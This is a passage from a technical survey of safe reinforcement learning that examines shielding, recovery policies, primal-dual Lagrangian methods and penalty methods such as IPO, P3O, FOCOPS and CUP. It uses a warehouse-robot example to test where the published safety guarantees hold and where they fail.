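Before Recovery RL, control engineers could already prove such a switch safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) starts with a backup policy and an invariant set, which is a set of states from which the backup policy keeps the system safe forever. For the warehouse robot, the backup might be braking, and the invariant set might be the states where it is standing still away from traffic. A state is recoverable if the backup can bring the robot from that state into the invariant set within N steps without an accident.

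Before each action, the program uses a model of the dynamics to predict the state that the learned policy's action would lead to, and simulates the backup policy from there. If that state is recoverable, the robot takes the learned policy's action. Otherwise, it uses the backup policy.

*Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves safety by induction. The robot starts in a recoverable state. The program runs a learned action only after checking that it leads to another recoverable state. A backup action also leads to one, because the robot was already on a path that the backup can complete. Every state the robot visits is therefore recoverable and safe.

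If N is large enough, the simulation shows the collision while the robot that needs more than ten steps to stop still has room to brake. The simulation applies no discounting, and the program tests the backup before the robot depends on it.

The proof needs accurate predictions. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends the approach to random disturbances, but Goodall (2026) argues in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* that the extension relies on heuristics that break the guarantee.

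*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac and Akametalu, 2017) presents a method that requires only approximate knowledge of the dynamics. The method uses reachability analysis to compute where a controller can still avoid failure, and it also intervenes when new observations reduce confidence in that computation. A quadrotor using this method learned to fly without ever crashing. But reachability analysis has numerical errors, and *Verification of safety critical control policies using kernel methods* (Vertovec, Ober-Blöbaum and Margellos, 2022) models them statistically because the safety guarantee depends on them. The amount of computation also grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

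Thananjeyan and colleagues say that Recovery RL would have similar theoretical properties if the dynamics were known and an invariant set were available. That may well be true, but the method is meant for problems such as control from camera images, where neither condition holds.

### Which premises newer methods keep

Recent methods learn some of these components and assume the rest. Goodall takes a linear backup controller and its invariant set as given but learns the dynamics with Gaussian processes, statistical models that attach an uncertainty to each prediction. The guarantee requires that uncertainty to be well calibrated. Early in training it was not, and violations occurred. A small invariant set can also make the method too cautious. On a simulated hopping robot, the backup intervened at every step, so the robot earned only the reward for staying upright.

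*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns the backup policy but keeps a known set of safe states as its target. On a simulated quadrotor, the share of recoverable states was 84% with the learned backup, compared with 60% with a hand-designed one. *SAFTER* (2026) also checks whether a backup can recover, but only at sampled points over a finite horizon, so it relies on the assumption that nothing goes wrong between those points or after the horizon ends.

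*SEVI* (2026) is closer to Recovery RL. It trains a recovery policy on 200 trajectories in which a person steered a robot out of trouble, and keeps the learned actions close to that person's. The reward for recovery depends only on the predicted risk, so a wrong prediction can cause errors in both the switch and the recovery policy.

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) addresses the conditional in *Recovery RL* most directly. Its critic predicts the risk of taking an action and then following only the backup policy, which removes the circular definition. The method doesn't discount that risk and gives each step t its own limit ε_t, with the limits summing to at most ε.

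Their Theorem 1 bounds the total probability of a violation by ε, but the argument supports only a bound of 2ε, because the backup's risk at the start is added to the per-step limits. Suppose ε is 10% and each of 100 steps has a limit of 0.1%. The robot starts on a wet floor where every action has a 9% chance of a fall, which the theorem allows. After that the backup is perfectly safe, but the task policy takes a risk of just under 0.1% at each remaining step. The rule permits all these actions, yet the robot falls in nearly 18% of episodes. Adding the starting risk to the bound, as Wagener and colleagues do, repairs the theorem.

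When the dynamics are unknown and the number of states is finite, Goodall and Belardinelli estimate the dynamics by counting transitions. They assume that danger shows up within a fixed horizon. The number of visits required for each state and action grows with the number of states multiplied by the square of the ratio of the horizon to the permitted error. For a horizon of 10 steps and an error of 0.001, that square is 10⁸. Their deep version simulates the backup in a neural network's model of the environment, and its guarantee assumes that this model is accurate enough.

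## Primal-dual methods: zero duality gap and averaged policies

Primal-dual methods add the constraint to the objective, weighted by a Lagrange multiplier, and adjust the multiplier as the policy changes. With exact quantities, the right multiplier gives this combined problem the same optimal value as the constrained one. But most of the safety theorems for these methods apply to an average over all the policies produced during training, while the robot runs only one of them.

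### Putting a price on cost

For a policy π and a multiplier λ ≥ 0, the Lagrangian is

ℒ(π, λ) = J(π) − λ · (J_C(π) − d)

With λ fixed, maximising ℒ is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which each step earns its reward minus λ times its cost. Training alternates between two updates:

1. Improve the policy on this combined reward.
2. Replace λ with λ + η(J_C(π) − d), or with zero if that is negative, where η is a step size.

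Suppose the warehouse robot makes one decision per episode. It can take a risky route past a blind corner, with reward 1 and cost 1, or a clear route, with reward 0 and cost 0. The limit on expected cost is 0.4. If the robot takes the risky route with probability x, its expected reward and expected cost are both x, so the best feasible policy has x = 0.4 and an expected reward of 0.4.

The Lagrangian subtracts λ times the difference between the cost and its limit from the reward, which gives x − λ(x − 0.4), or (1 − λ)x + 0.4λ. If λ is below 1, the Lagrangian is largest at x = 1, where it equals 1 − 0.6λ. If λ is above 1, it is largest at x = 0, where it equals 0.4λ.

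The dual function q(λ) is the best value any policy can achieve at a given multiplier λ. It is never lower than the best feasible reward, because a feasible policy has J_C(π) ≤ d and the penalty therefore doesn't reduce its value. The dual problem is to find the multiplier that minimizes q(λ). In this example the minimum is q(λ) = 0.4, at λ = 1. The duality gap is the difference between this minimum and the best feasible reward, which is zero here.

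### Why the gap is zero

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the gap is zero for every CMDP in which rewards and costs are bounded, some policy keeps every cost strictly below its limit, and the agent may use any policy, including any randomized one.

This is surprising because expected reward is not a concave function of the policy, and without concavity a duality gap is normal. The proof works with visits instead of policies, as the linear program for small CMDPs does. If two policies have visits ρ₁ and ρ₂, any weighted average of the two is also the visits of some policy. Reward and cost are linear in the visits, so the new policy's reward and cost are the same weighted average of the old ones.

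Plotting each policy's cost on the horizontal axis and its reward on the vertical gives a convex set, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. For a multiplier λ, q(λ) is the height at cost d of the line with slope λ that touches the set from above. Because the set is convex, some line touches it from above at cost d, so the lowest q(λ) equals the best feasible reward. The strictly feasible policy ensures that this line isn't vertical, which would require an infinite multiplier.

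In the example, the set is the line segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1). If the robot may use only deterministic policies, only the two endpoints remain. The line of slope 1 still touches both, so the dual value is still 0.4. But the only feasible policy is now the completely safe one, which earns 0, so the duality gap is 0.4.

A continuous state can close this gap again. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (Rozada, Ding and colleagues, 2024) proves that deterministic policies have no gap if no single state ever has positive probability. The robot could then use the last digits of a noisy position reading in place of a random draw, and cut the corner when they fall in the lowest 40% of their range. A network that responds smoothly to its inputs could not easily represent such a policy.

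The duality gap can also return when the transition probabilities are uncertain. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs a problem with a positive gap, in which the policy must do well under the worst probabilities in a given range. The gap disappears when the range shrinks to a single value.

### What a neural network adds to the gap

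Paternain and colleagues extend their theorem to classes of policies that are rich enough. They call a class ε-universal if, for every possible policy, it contains one whose action probabilities differ by at most ε at each state, summed over actions. Their bound on the loss in dual value is

(B₀ + λ_ε · B) · ε/(1 − γ)

where B₀ and B are the largest reward and cost per step, and λ_ε is the best multiplier for a slightly tighter limit.

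The argument starts from the best unrestricted policy for the tighter limit. The closest network policy has only a slightly higher cost, so it meets the original limit, and its reward is nearly as high. This also bounds the duality gap within the class of network policies.

But the printed bound is too small for discounted totals. Suppose the robot earns 1 at every step in an aisle and nothing once it has left, the cost limit doesn't matter, and γ is 0.99. Under the best policy, the robot never leaves and earns 100. If every network in the class makes it leave with a probability of at least 0.5% per step, ε is 0.01 and the robot earns about 67 under the best network. The loss is 33, but the printed bound is only 1. The paper's lemma bounds the difference in visits after scaling them to sum to 1, and undoing that scaling takes another factor of 1/(1 − γ). The corrected bound on the loss and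 the tightening of the limit therefore both grow with ε/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99 and B₀, B and λ_ε all equal to 1, keeping the bound on the loss to 1 requires an ε of at most 0.00005.

The networks in common use may not come close to approximating every policy. Paternain and colleagues concede that a policy network usually outputs only the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance. A single bell curve over steering angles cannot put 40% of its probability on a sharp left, 60% on a sharp right and almost none in between. Deterministic policies are an extreme case, because a fair coin toss differs from either fixed choice by 1. With ε equal to 1, the tighter limit in the example would be 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, which no policy can meet. The bound is then vacuous, as it has to be for a class with a duality gap of 0.4.

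Their convergence theorem also assumes that, for every multiplier, the learning algorithm finds a policy whose Lagrangian is within δ of the best possible. The dual value then converges to the optimum within an error of δ plus terms for the step size and ε. They tested this on a grid with a safe and an unsafe bridge, where the agent had to avoid the unsafe one with 99% probability. When they solved each inner problem exactly, the gap effectively vanished. With a single policy gradient step per multiplier update, it shrank more slowly and only came close to zero. Nobody knows δ for a deep network on a hard task, because measuring it would require knowing the best policy for each multiplier.

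### The right price and the wrong policy

Even with δ and ε at zero, the theorem concerns the value of the dual problem and not the policy. In the two-route example with a step size of 0.1, exact training settles into this cycle:

| Multiplier | Best policy | Cost | Next multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | risky | 1 | 1.05 |
| 1.05 | safe | 0 | 1.01 |
| 1.01 | safe | 0 | 0.97 |
| 0.97 | risky | 1 | 1.03 |
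| 1.03 | safe | 0 | 0.99 |

The dual value stays within 0.02 of the optimum throughout, and the average cost over the cycle is exactly 0.4. But 40% of the iterates always take the risky route, with a cost two and a half times the limit, and the other 60% earn no reward. A smaller step size keeps the multiplier closer to 1 but doesn't change these percentages.

Knowing that the right multiplier is 1 would not help either. At that multiplier both routes are worth the same, so every policy is optimal, including the one that always takes the risky route. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) prove in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the best constrained policies are always among the best policies at the optimal multiplier, but other policies may be too. They argue that such ties are common. An unconstrained problem always has a deterministic solution, so whenever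 the constrained problem requires randomness, at least two policies must tie.

Practical methods change the policy gradually, but this doesn't solve the problem. The standard update multiplies each action's probability by an exponential of its estimated value. Even with infinitely small steps, if the robot starts with x = 0.5 and λ = 0.5, x keeps cycling between about 0.17 and 0.66. Finite steps can only widen the cycle, until the multiplier reaches zero or the program's cap.

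In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) saw the same thing in simulation, on a random problem with five states, five actions and five steps per episode. The standard method kept breaking the limit for as long as it ran. A larger learning rate made it swing faster, but just as far.

### What averaged theorems leave out

It takes only a few lines to prove that the average policy meets the limit. Each multiplier update adds at least η(J_C(π_k) − d) to λ. Adding up K updates gives

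average cost − d ≤ (λ_K − λ₀)/(ηK)

If the multiplier stays bounded, the right side shrinks to zero as the number of updates grows. With η = 0.1 and a multiplier that rises from 0 to 1, the average cost after 1,000 updates is at most 0.01 over the limit. This inequality holds for both tables and neural networks, even if the policies are poor. But keeping the multiplier bounded depends on good policies, because the multiplier would rise forever if they never learned to reduce the cost to the limit.

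The averaged policy is a mixture that draws one of the K iterates at random and follows it for a whole episode. It is often only a step in the proof. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) uses a mixture to bound violations and calls it "a purely analytical device", because the algorithm never computes or runs it.

An engineer who stops training at an arbitrary point in the cycle has a 40% chance of deploying the wholly risky policy, which the theorem about averaged policies does not cover. Testing the saved networks and keeping one that meets the limit would be safe, but in the example it would earn no reward, because the only iterate that meets the limit is the wholly safe one.

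Averaging the networks' weights, instead of choosing among the networks at random, can produce a policy that violates the constraint. Suppose the policy has a single weight θ and takes the risky route with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ). If 40% of the iterates have θ = 10 and 60% have θ = −5, the random mixture takes the risky route about 40% of the time. The average weight is 1, which gives a probability of 73%, nearly twice the limit.

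Averaging weights is less predictable in larger networks, because many sets of weights can produce the same policy. Two networks that differ only in the order of their hidden units compute the same function, but the average of their weights may compute a different one. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues write that the average is over "policies, not parameterizations", and they know of no general way to describe the averaged policy other than storing every set of weights.

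Averaging the networks' action probabilities at each state also fails. Suppose speeding through the second of two junctions causes a crash. One policy turns left at the first junction and brakes at the second. Another policy turns right at the first junction and never reaches the second, but would speed through it if it did. Both policies are safe, but their state-by-state average turns left half the time and then speeds half the time, so it crashes in a quarter of episodes.

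### Running the mixture

The direct solution is to store the iterates and draw one at the start of every episode. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that this takes a lot of memory and that the constraint then holds only on average over the draws.

Memory is a minor problem for small robots. For the humanoid in Achiam and colleagues' experiments, 1,000 copies of the policy network would take about 36 megabytes. The second objection is more serious. Suppose the robot chooses between its two routes at each of 1,000 steps, with a cost limit of 400 per episode. A policy that tosses a weighted coin at every step has a total cost close to 400 in nearly every episode, with a standard deviation of about 15. The mixture has the same average, but its total cost is 1,000 in 40% of episodes and zero in the rest.

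Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose state augmentation. They give the policy the multiplier as an extra input and train the policy to perform well for every value of the multiplier. After training, the robot still updates the multiplier. It runs for a fixed number of steps, compares its measured constraint value with the limit, adjusts the multiplier and continues. The multiplier therefore records how far over the limit the robot has been.

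They prove (Theorem 1) that the long-run average cost of the robot's actual trajectory meets the limit with probability 1, and that its reward is close to optimal. In the two-route example, the deployed robot would repeat the cycle in the table, taking the risky route in exactly two of every five episodes. Any stretch of n episodes would cost at most 0.4n + 0.8, since the multiplier never moves by more than 0.08. Drawing policies at random from the mixture gives no such bound, because the risky policy can come up many times in a row.

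Violations still cancel out over time, and the robot needs a reliable measurement of cost for as long as it operates. The theorem doesn't restrict the form of the policy, but it also assumes that the policy is exactly optimal for every multiplier used during operation, which a trained neural network won't be.

The experiments used simpler policies. In the largest, an agent had to divide its time among four regions, and its average action was a weighted sum of fixed functions of its position. All 100 test runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements. In a three-state version, an ordinary primal-dual method also met its constraints on average, but its policy took about 8,000 episodes to respond after the multiplier passed the critical value.

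*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) adds the running total of constraint violation to the state and proves that this total is at most of order √T after T steps.

### Making the last policy converge

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) instead change the training so that the cycle dies out. In *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, they add two terms to the Lagrangian, both with weight τ. One rewards the policy for randomness, and the other pulls the multiplier towards zero.

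In the two-route example, the best policy for a given λ is then x = 1/(1 + e^((λ−1)/τ)), which changes smoothly with λ instead of jumping. Training settles where x = 0.4 + τλ. With τ = 0.1, that happens at λ = 1 and x = 0.5, so the robot has a single, stable policy, but it exceeds the limit of 0.4. Reducing τ to 0.01 brings x down to 0.41. The alternative is to train with a tighter limit. With τ = 0.1 and a training limit of 0.29, x settles at about 0.394. Ding and colleagues prove that a suitable margin always exists if the target accuracy is high enough.

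A small τ makes the policy very sensitive to the multiplier. At τ = 0.1, a multiplier that is 0.01 too low raises the robot's cost from 0.4 to about 0.42. At τ = 0.01, the same error raises it to 0.64. This helps explain why the proofs require so many updates. Ding and colleagues' method needs on the order of 1/ε⁶ updates to bring the last policy within ε of both the best reward and the limit, where ε is now the permitted error. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an ε of 0.01 requires 10¹² updates.

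Their theorem handles one constraint and covers tabular policies and log-linear ones, in which each action's probability depends on a weighted sum of fixed features. For log-linear policies, the squared error in the estimated values must be of order ε⁸.

Lu and colleagues reduce the number of updates to order 1/ε^3.5 and allow several constraints, again for tabular and log-linear policies. Their condition on the features demands similar accuracy to the earlier one, although they present it as weaker. They limit the largest error at any state and action to order ε⁴, while the earlier condition limits the average squared error to order ε⁸.

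A second approach keeps the Lagrangian unchanged and adds a prediction step, which uses the latest gradient to anticipate the next one. *ReLOAD* (2023) proves last-iterate convergence for a method of this type that works directly on the visits. According to Müller and colleagues, the updates in that proof have no efficient implementation. A prediction method by Ding and colleagues converges much faster than their first method, but its proof covers only tabular policies, and its speed depends on a constant that nobody knows in advance.

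### Counting every violation

Even if the last policy meets the limit, many earlier ones may have violated it. Müller and colleagues therefore compare two ways of adding up violations during training. The weak total adds J_C(π_k) − d for every iterate, so an unusually safe policy can cancel an unsafe one. The strong total adds only the positive terms. For the five policies in the table, the weak total is 2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = 0, while the strong total is 1.2 and grows by 1.2 with each further cycle.

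They prove that a method much like that of Ding and colleagues keeps the strong total over K episodes to order K^0.93, in an unknown tabular problem with any number of constraints. Since this grows more slowly than K, the share of episodes with a violation above any given size goes to zero. But with all constants set to 1, the theorem needs about 10²⁸ episodes to ensure that at most 10% of them exceed the limit by 0.1 or more. Their simulations did much better. They point out that no method can be safe in every episode without prior knowledge, because it has to try an action to learn that the action is dangerous.

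*Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) had earlier reached order √K, but its method takes much more computation per episode. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) keeps the total violation almost constant, however long training lasts. It tightens the limit by a margin that starts large and shrinks no faster than the errors it has to cover. The last policy also converges, though again only for tabular problems.

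*Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) proves a strong total of order √K for problems with linear structure. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) lets a general regression method predict rewards and costs, but only for problems where actions don't affect the next state.

| Method | Policies or problems covered | What the proof limits | Can violations cancel? |
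| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stored mixture | any, if the multiplier stays bounded | average over iterates | yes |
| Calvo-Fullana and colleagues | any that is optimal at every multiplier | long-run average of one trajectory | yes, over time |
| Ding and colleagues | tabular, log-linear | each policy after enough updates | not after that point |
| *ReLOAD* | tabular | the last policy, in the limit | not in the limit |
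| Lu and colleagues | tabular, log-linear | the final policy | not for that policy |
| Müller and colleagues (2024) | tabular | total over training, and the last policy | no |
| Zuo and colleagues | tabular | total over training, and the last policy | no |
| *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* | linear | total over training | no |

Two papers state last-iterate convergence theorems for general differentiable policies: *Last-Iterate Convergence of General Parameterized Policies in Constrained MDPs* (2024) for one constraint, and *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) for several. According to Lu and colleagues' comparison, the 2024 theorem and an earlier one by the 2025 paper's group both assume that the policy's Fisher information matrix is non-degenerate, meaning that every small change in the weights must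 noticeably change the policy. A neural network would have to meet this condition for either of those two theorems to cover it.

Log-linear policies fail this condition, and so do ordinary networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Doubling the weights into such a unit and halving the weights out of it doesn't change the policy. Lu and colleagues leave general function approximation, which includes deep networks, to future work.

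## Penalties and early stopping in place of constraints

Primal-dual methods adjust the weight on cost during training. Related methods either add a fixed penalty to the objective or solve the constrained problem for an idealised policy and train the network to imitate the solution. These methods need only ordinary gradient steps, without CPO's matrix H or line search. Their theorems describe the exact solution to each update's optimisation problem, but their implementations take only a limited number of gradient steps towards it.

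### A barrier just inside the limit

Liu, Ding and Liu (2019), in *IPO*, add a logarithmic barrier to the objective, as LBPO does. Their method, interior-point policy optimization, chooses the policy π that maximises

(clipped reward surrogate) + (1/t) · log(d − J_C(π))

With a larger t, the barrier affects only policies closer to the limit. The reward term comes from proximal policy optimization (PPO), a 2017 method that replaces the trust region with clipping. PPO compares the new and old probabilities of each sampled action. Once their ratio has moved by a set amount, usually 20%, in the direction that raises the objective, moving it further doesn't raise the objective any more.

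In the two-route problem of the previous section, expected reward and expected cost both equal x, the probability of taking the risky route, and the limit on cost is 0.4. IPO maximises x + log(0.4 − x)/t, which is highest at x = 0.4 − 1/t. With t = 20, the robot takes the risky route with probability 0.35, which is under the limit. By Theorem 1 of the paper, the barrier lowers the achieved objective by at most m/t, where m is the number of constraints, provided that the solution is strictly under every limit. In this example it lowers the objective by exactly 1/t.

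The proof takes a policy at which the barrier objective has zero slope and treats it as the best policy for a certain Lagrange multiplier. This step is valid for convex problems, but training a network's weights is not a convex problem. Suppose the robot can't randomise and must choose between two feasible routes: the clear route, with no reward or cost, and a third route, with reward 0.3 and cost 0.3999. With t = 20, the barrier subtracts 0.46 from the third route's score and 0.05 from the clear route's. IPO therefore picks the clear route and gives up 0.3 in reward, six times the loss the theorem allows.

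That failure only lowers reward, but other premises affect safety. IPO's logarithmic barrier is undefined for a policy over the cost limit, so training must start from a strictly feasible policy. Liu and colleagues' algorithm doesn't specify what to do without one. The usual formula for the barrier's slope changes sign past the limit, so a program that kept using it would push the cost up.

Starting with a feasible policy doesn't ensure that later policies stay feasible, because a gradient step can jump over the barrier. At x = 0.3 and t = 20, the slope of the objective is 0.5, so a step size of 0.3 takes x to 0.45.

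The barrier also depends on an estimate of the cost. If the estimate is too low by b, the program computes log(d − (J_C(π) − b)), which is finite for any true cost below d + b, so the barrier moves from d to d + b. With b = 0.1 and t = 20, the robot settles at x = 0.45, and the barrier would allow any x up to 0.5.

An exact barrier would always keep the cost below the limit. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) tested IPO on nine simulated tasks with a limit of 25, and IPO's average cost late in training exceeded the limit on eight of them, by 0.6 to 9.7. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of estimation error from the effects of oversized steps or infeasible starts.

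### A penalty that starts at the limit

Penalised proximal policy optimization (P3O) has no barrier inside the limit. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, charge nothing for a feasible policy and a constant rate κ for every unit of cost over the limit:

maximise (reward surrogate) − κ · max(0, predicted cost − d)

This is a hinge penalty, named for the bend in its graph at d. In the two-route problem the objective is x − κ · max(0, x − 0.4). Its slope is 1 below the limit and 1 − κ above it. If κ is less than 1, the objective keeps rising to x = 1, and the robot always takes the risky route. If κ is greater than 1, the objective peaks at exactly 0.4, the constrained optimum. Raising κ from 0.99 to 1.01 therefore reduces the cost from two and a half times the limit to exactly the limit.

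A penalty is exact if some finite weight gives the same solution as the constraint. The hinge is exact, but a quadratic penalty, (κ/2) · max(0, x − 0.4)², is not. Its slope is zero at the limit, so for any finite κ, a small enough violation gains more reward than it loses to the penalty.

| Penalty | Weight | Chosen x |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hinge | κ = 0.9 | 1 |
| Hinge | κ = 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Quadratic | κ = 20 | 0.45 |
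| Quadratic | κ = 100 | 0.41 |
| Log barrier | t = 20 | 0.35 |
| Log barrier | t = 100 | 0.39 |

Theorem 1 of the P3O paper states that the penalised and constrained problems have the same solutions if κ is at least the largest optimal Lagrange multiplier. It should require κ to be strictly larger. In the two-route problem the optimal multiplier is 1, and with κ = 1 every x from 0.4 to 1 scores the same.

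The proof also assumes that the constrained optimum maximises the Lagrangian, which can fail when the policy class isn't convex. If the robot can't randomise, the risky route scores 1 − 0.6κ and the clear route scores 0, so the robot takes the risky route until κ exceeds 1.67, even though the optimal multiplier is still 1.

Nobody knows the optimal multiplier before training. Zhang, Shen and colleagues suggest raising κ at every gradient step up to some maximum, but their experiments use a fixed κ of 20 and rescale the reward and cost advantages to the same spread. Rescaling cancels differences in units, which helps explain why one value worked across their tasks. In the original units, the effective weight on the cost is 20 times the spread of the reward advantages divided by the spread of the cost advantages. If the cost advantages vary 25 times as much as the reward advantages, the effective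 weight is 0.8, which is too low for a task whose optimal multiplier is 1.

Setting κ very high has its own cost. Like CPO, P3O predicts a new policy's cost from the states that the old policy visited. Theorem 2 bounds the resulting error in the objective, and the proof gives the bound as

(1 + κm) · √(2δ) · γε/(1−γ)

where δ is the KL divergence between the policies and ε is the largest expected advantage at any state, for reward or cost. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99 and KL threshold of 0.01, this is about 14 · (1 + κm) · ε. But each surrogate averages expected advantages that never exceed ε, so the error can't be larger than 2 · (1 + κm) · ε in any case. The bound is vacuous until the KL divergence falls below about 0.0002, a fiftieth of the threshold.

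### Solving first and projecting afterwards

Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, start from CPO's trust-region problem but solve it over all possible policies instead of over network weights. In that larger set the problem is convex, and for a feasible old policy π_k the solution has a simple form:

π*(a|s) is proportional to π_k(a|s) · exp((A(s,a) − λ·A_C(s,a))/τ)

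FOCOPS first finds a target policy, π*, that makes actions with a high reward advantage more likely and actions with a high cost advantage less likely. The cost limit and the KL cap determine the multiplier λ and the temperature τ, which controls the size of the change. FOCOPS then trains the network to match π* as closely as possible, measured by KL divergence at the sampled states.

FOCOPS inherits CPO's bound on the violation, but the bound applies to π*, while the robot runs a network that only approximates π*. For example, if π* takes the risky route with probability 0.4, a network with a KL divergence of only 0.01 from π* may take that route with probability 0.47.

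The program doesn't compute π* exactly either. Finding the right λ and τ would require a sum or integral over all actions at every state, which Zhang, Vuong and Ross call impractical. They fix τ at 1.5 in their speed-limit experiments and change λ by a small step proportional to the gap between the old policy's cost and the limit. Their formula for that step also includes the expected advantage under π*, which they set to zero because π* should be close to the old policy.

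Suppose the robot's old policy has x = 0.35 and λ is still at its starting value of zero. The exact solution would stop at x = 0.4. With τ = 1.5, the program's target multiplies the odds of the risky route by e^(1/1.5), or 1.95. This raises x to 0.51, which violates the constraint, and a perfect projection would reproduce the violation.

Constrained update projection (CUP) reverses the order. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization*, first improve reward without regard to cost, then move to the nearest policy that satisfies

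J_C(π_k) + (surrogate change in cost) + β√D ≤ d

where D is the KL divergence from the old policy. This is the constraint from CPO's provably safe update, with an adjustable β. If β is large enough, the new policy is feasible.

CUP's Theorem 2 instead bounds the violation by a quantity proportional to β, and the paper concludes that the method becomes safe as β shrinks to zero. That can't be right, because β sets the safety margin. When β is zero there is no margin, and the constraint can be CPO's surrogate, which predicted 0.2 extra bumps for the policy that drove fast in the narrow aisle, when that policy caused 10. If the old policy was one bump under the limit, the projection would accept the new one at nine bumps over, while the theorem would allow no violation. The bound also grows with the number of states. With a discount factor of 0.99 and advantage estimates that give the observed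 costs a weight of 0.95, one of its factors is about 78 times that number, so the bound is infinite for a robot with continuous sensor readings.

Yang, Ji and colleagues replace the projection with a primal-dual problem. They justify this by treating the projection as convex over policies, but acknowledge in a footnote that it can be non-convex over the network's weights. Their proof also needs a policy whose cost is strictly below the limit d. They say the old policy always qualifies, but it does so only if its cost is below d.

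In the program, the projection no longer contains β or tests the constraint. It minimises KL divergence plus λ times the predicted change in cost, where λ depends on the costs of earlier policies. While those policies remain under the limit, λ stays at zero. The projection then minimises only KL divergence, so it returns the reward-improving policy unchanged, whatever its cost.

### What early stopping leaves unchecked

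"Early stopping" covers several practices. In FOCOPS and P3O, it means ending an update's gradient steps when the sampled KL divergence from the old policy passes a threshold. This keeps the new policy near the data, where the surrogate is most accurate. But KL divergence measures the size of a change, not its direction. For a robot with x = 0.35, the divergence reaches 0.02, the threshold in FOCOPS's speed-limit experiments, at both x = 0.26 and x = 0.45. The check treats these policies alike, although only one is feasible. In the FOCOPS example above, it would stop the update at about 0.45, on the way to 0.51.

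The programs also check the divergence after taking a step, and they keep the step that crossed the threshold, whereas CPO's line search would undo it.

If the old policy is already over the limit, a KL threshold slows its return below the limit. From x = 0.6, a threshold of 0.02 allows a change of just under 0.1 per update. The robot needs three updates to get back to 0.4, and it has to run the two unsafe policies in between to collect data. In P3O's version with a rising κ, the check may also end an update before κ is high enough. If κ starts at 0.5 and grows by 2% per step, it takes 36 steps to pass 1. An update that ends after 20 steps takes every one of them on an objective that favours the risky route.

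Programs also stop the solver inside an update early. CPO does this with its conjugate gradient method, and the penalty methods limit the number of gradient steps. The theorems about penalties concern the best policy for the penalised objective, which a truncated search may not reach. Suppose κ = 20 and a program repeatedly changes x by 0.01 times the slope. Then x climbs by 0.01 per step until it passes 0.4, where the slope becomes −19, and drops by 0.19 in a single step. The final policy depends on where in this cycle the program stops. Most stopping points are feasible but earn less reward than the limit allows. A weight barely above 1 avoids the large drops, but x then falls back so slowly that it is slightly over the limit for most steps.

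The third practice is ending training before an asymptotic guarantee applies. CUP's stated guarantee holds only as the number of updates goes to infinity. FOCOPS assumes a feasible starting policy, but it didn't have one on a simulated swimming robot. Zhang, Vuong and Ross point out that λ rises while the cost is too high, so the policy became feasible after some number of updates. They don't bound that number, so an engineer can't use the theory to decide when to stop.

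None of these stopping rules measures the new policy's true cost. CPO's line search comes closest, but it checks a prediction based on the old policy's data. Measuring the true cost requires running the new policy, which happens only in the next round of data collection, so any collisions happen before the cost is known. No round follows the last update, so the final policy's cost is never measured unless someone adds a separate test.

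### Why people use these methods anyway

Methods that replace constraints with penalties or early stopping give up little usable protection by lacking a bound, because CPO's bound is vacuous at practical step sizes. Zhang, Vuong and Ross also list the errors that CPO's program introduces and argue that FOCOPS eliminates two of them, the Taylor approximations and the incomplete matrix inversion. It does eliminate both, but it adds a projection error and a roughly estimated multiplier.

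Simple methods also have practical advantages. P3O can start from an infeasible policy without a separate recovery phase, and a second constraint only requires a second penalty term. Zhang, Vuong and Ross argue that simple methods make reinforcement learning accessible to researchers in other fields. In their tests, FOCOPS earned more reward than CPO and two Lagrangian methods on five of six simulated robots with speed limits, while keeping costs close to the limits.

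IPO can also be more cautious than CPO. When Liu and colleagues loosened the limit in a bomb-avoidance task to one bomb per episode, the count under CPO rose to about one, which was worse than the untrained starting policy. Under IPO it kept falling, to about 0.25. IPO's barrier rewards reducing cost even when the policy is under the limit, where CPO's constraint has no effect.

*End-to-End Humanoid Robot Safe and Comfortable Locomotion Policy* (2025) uses P3O to train a walking policy for a robot and describes the method as stable and effective in practice. Engineers must still tune the penalty weight for each constraint. P3O is a reasonable choice when training happens in simulation and someone tests the final policy before it controls a real robot, because those tests can catch an infeasible policy.

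### Newer penalty methods

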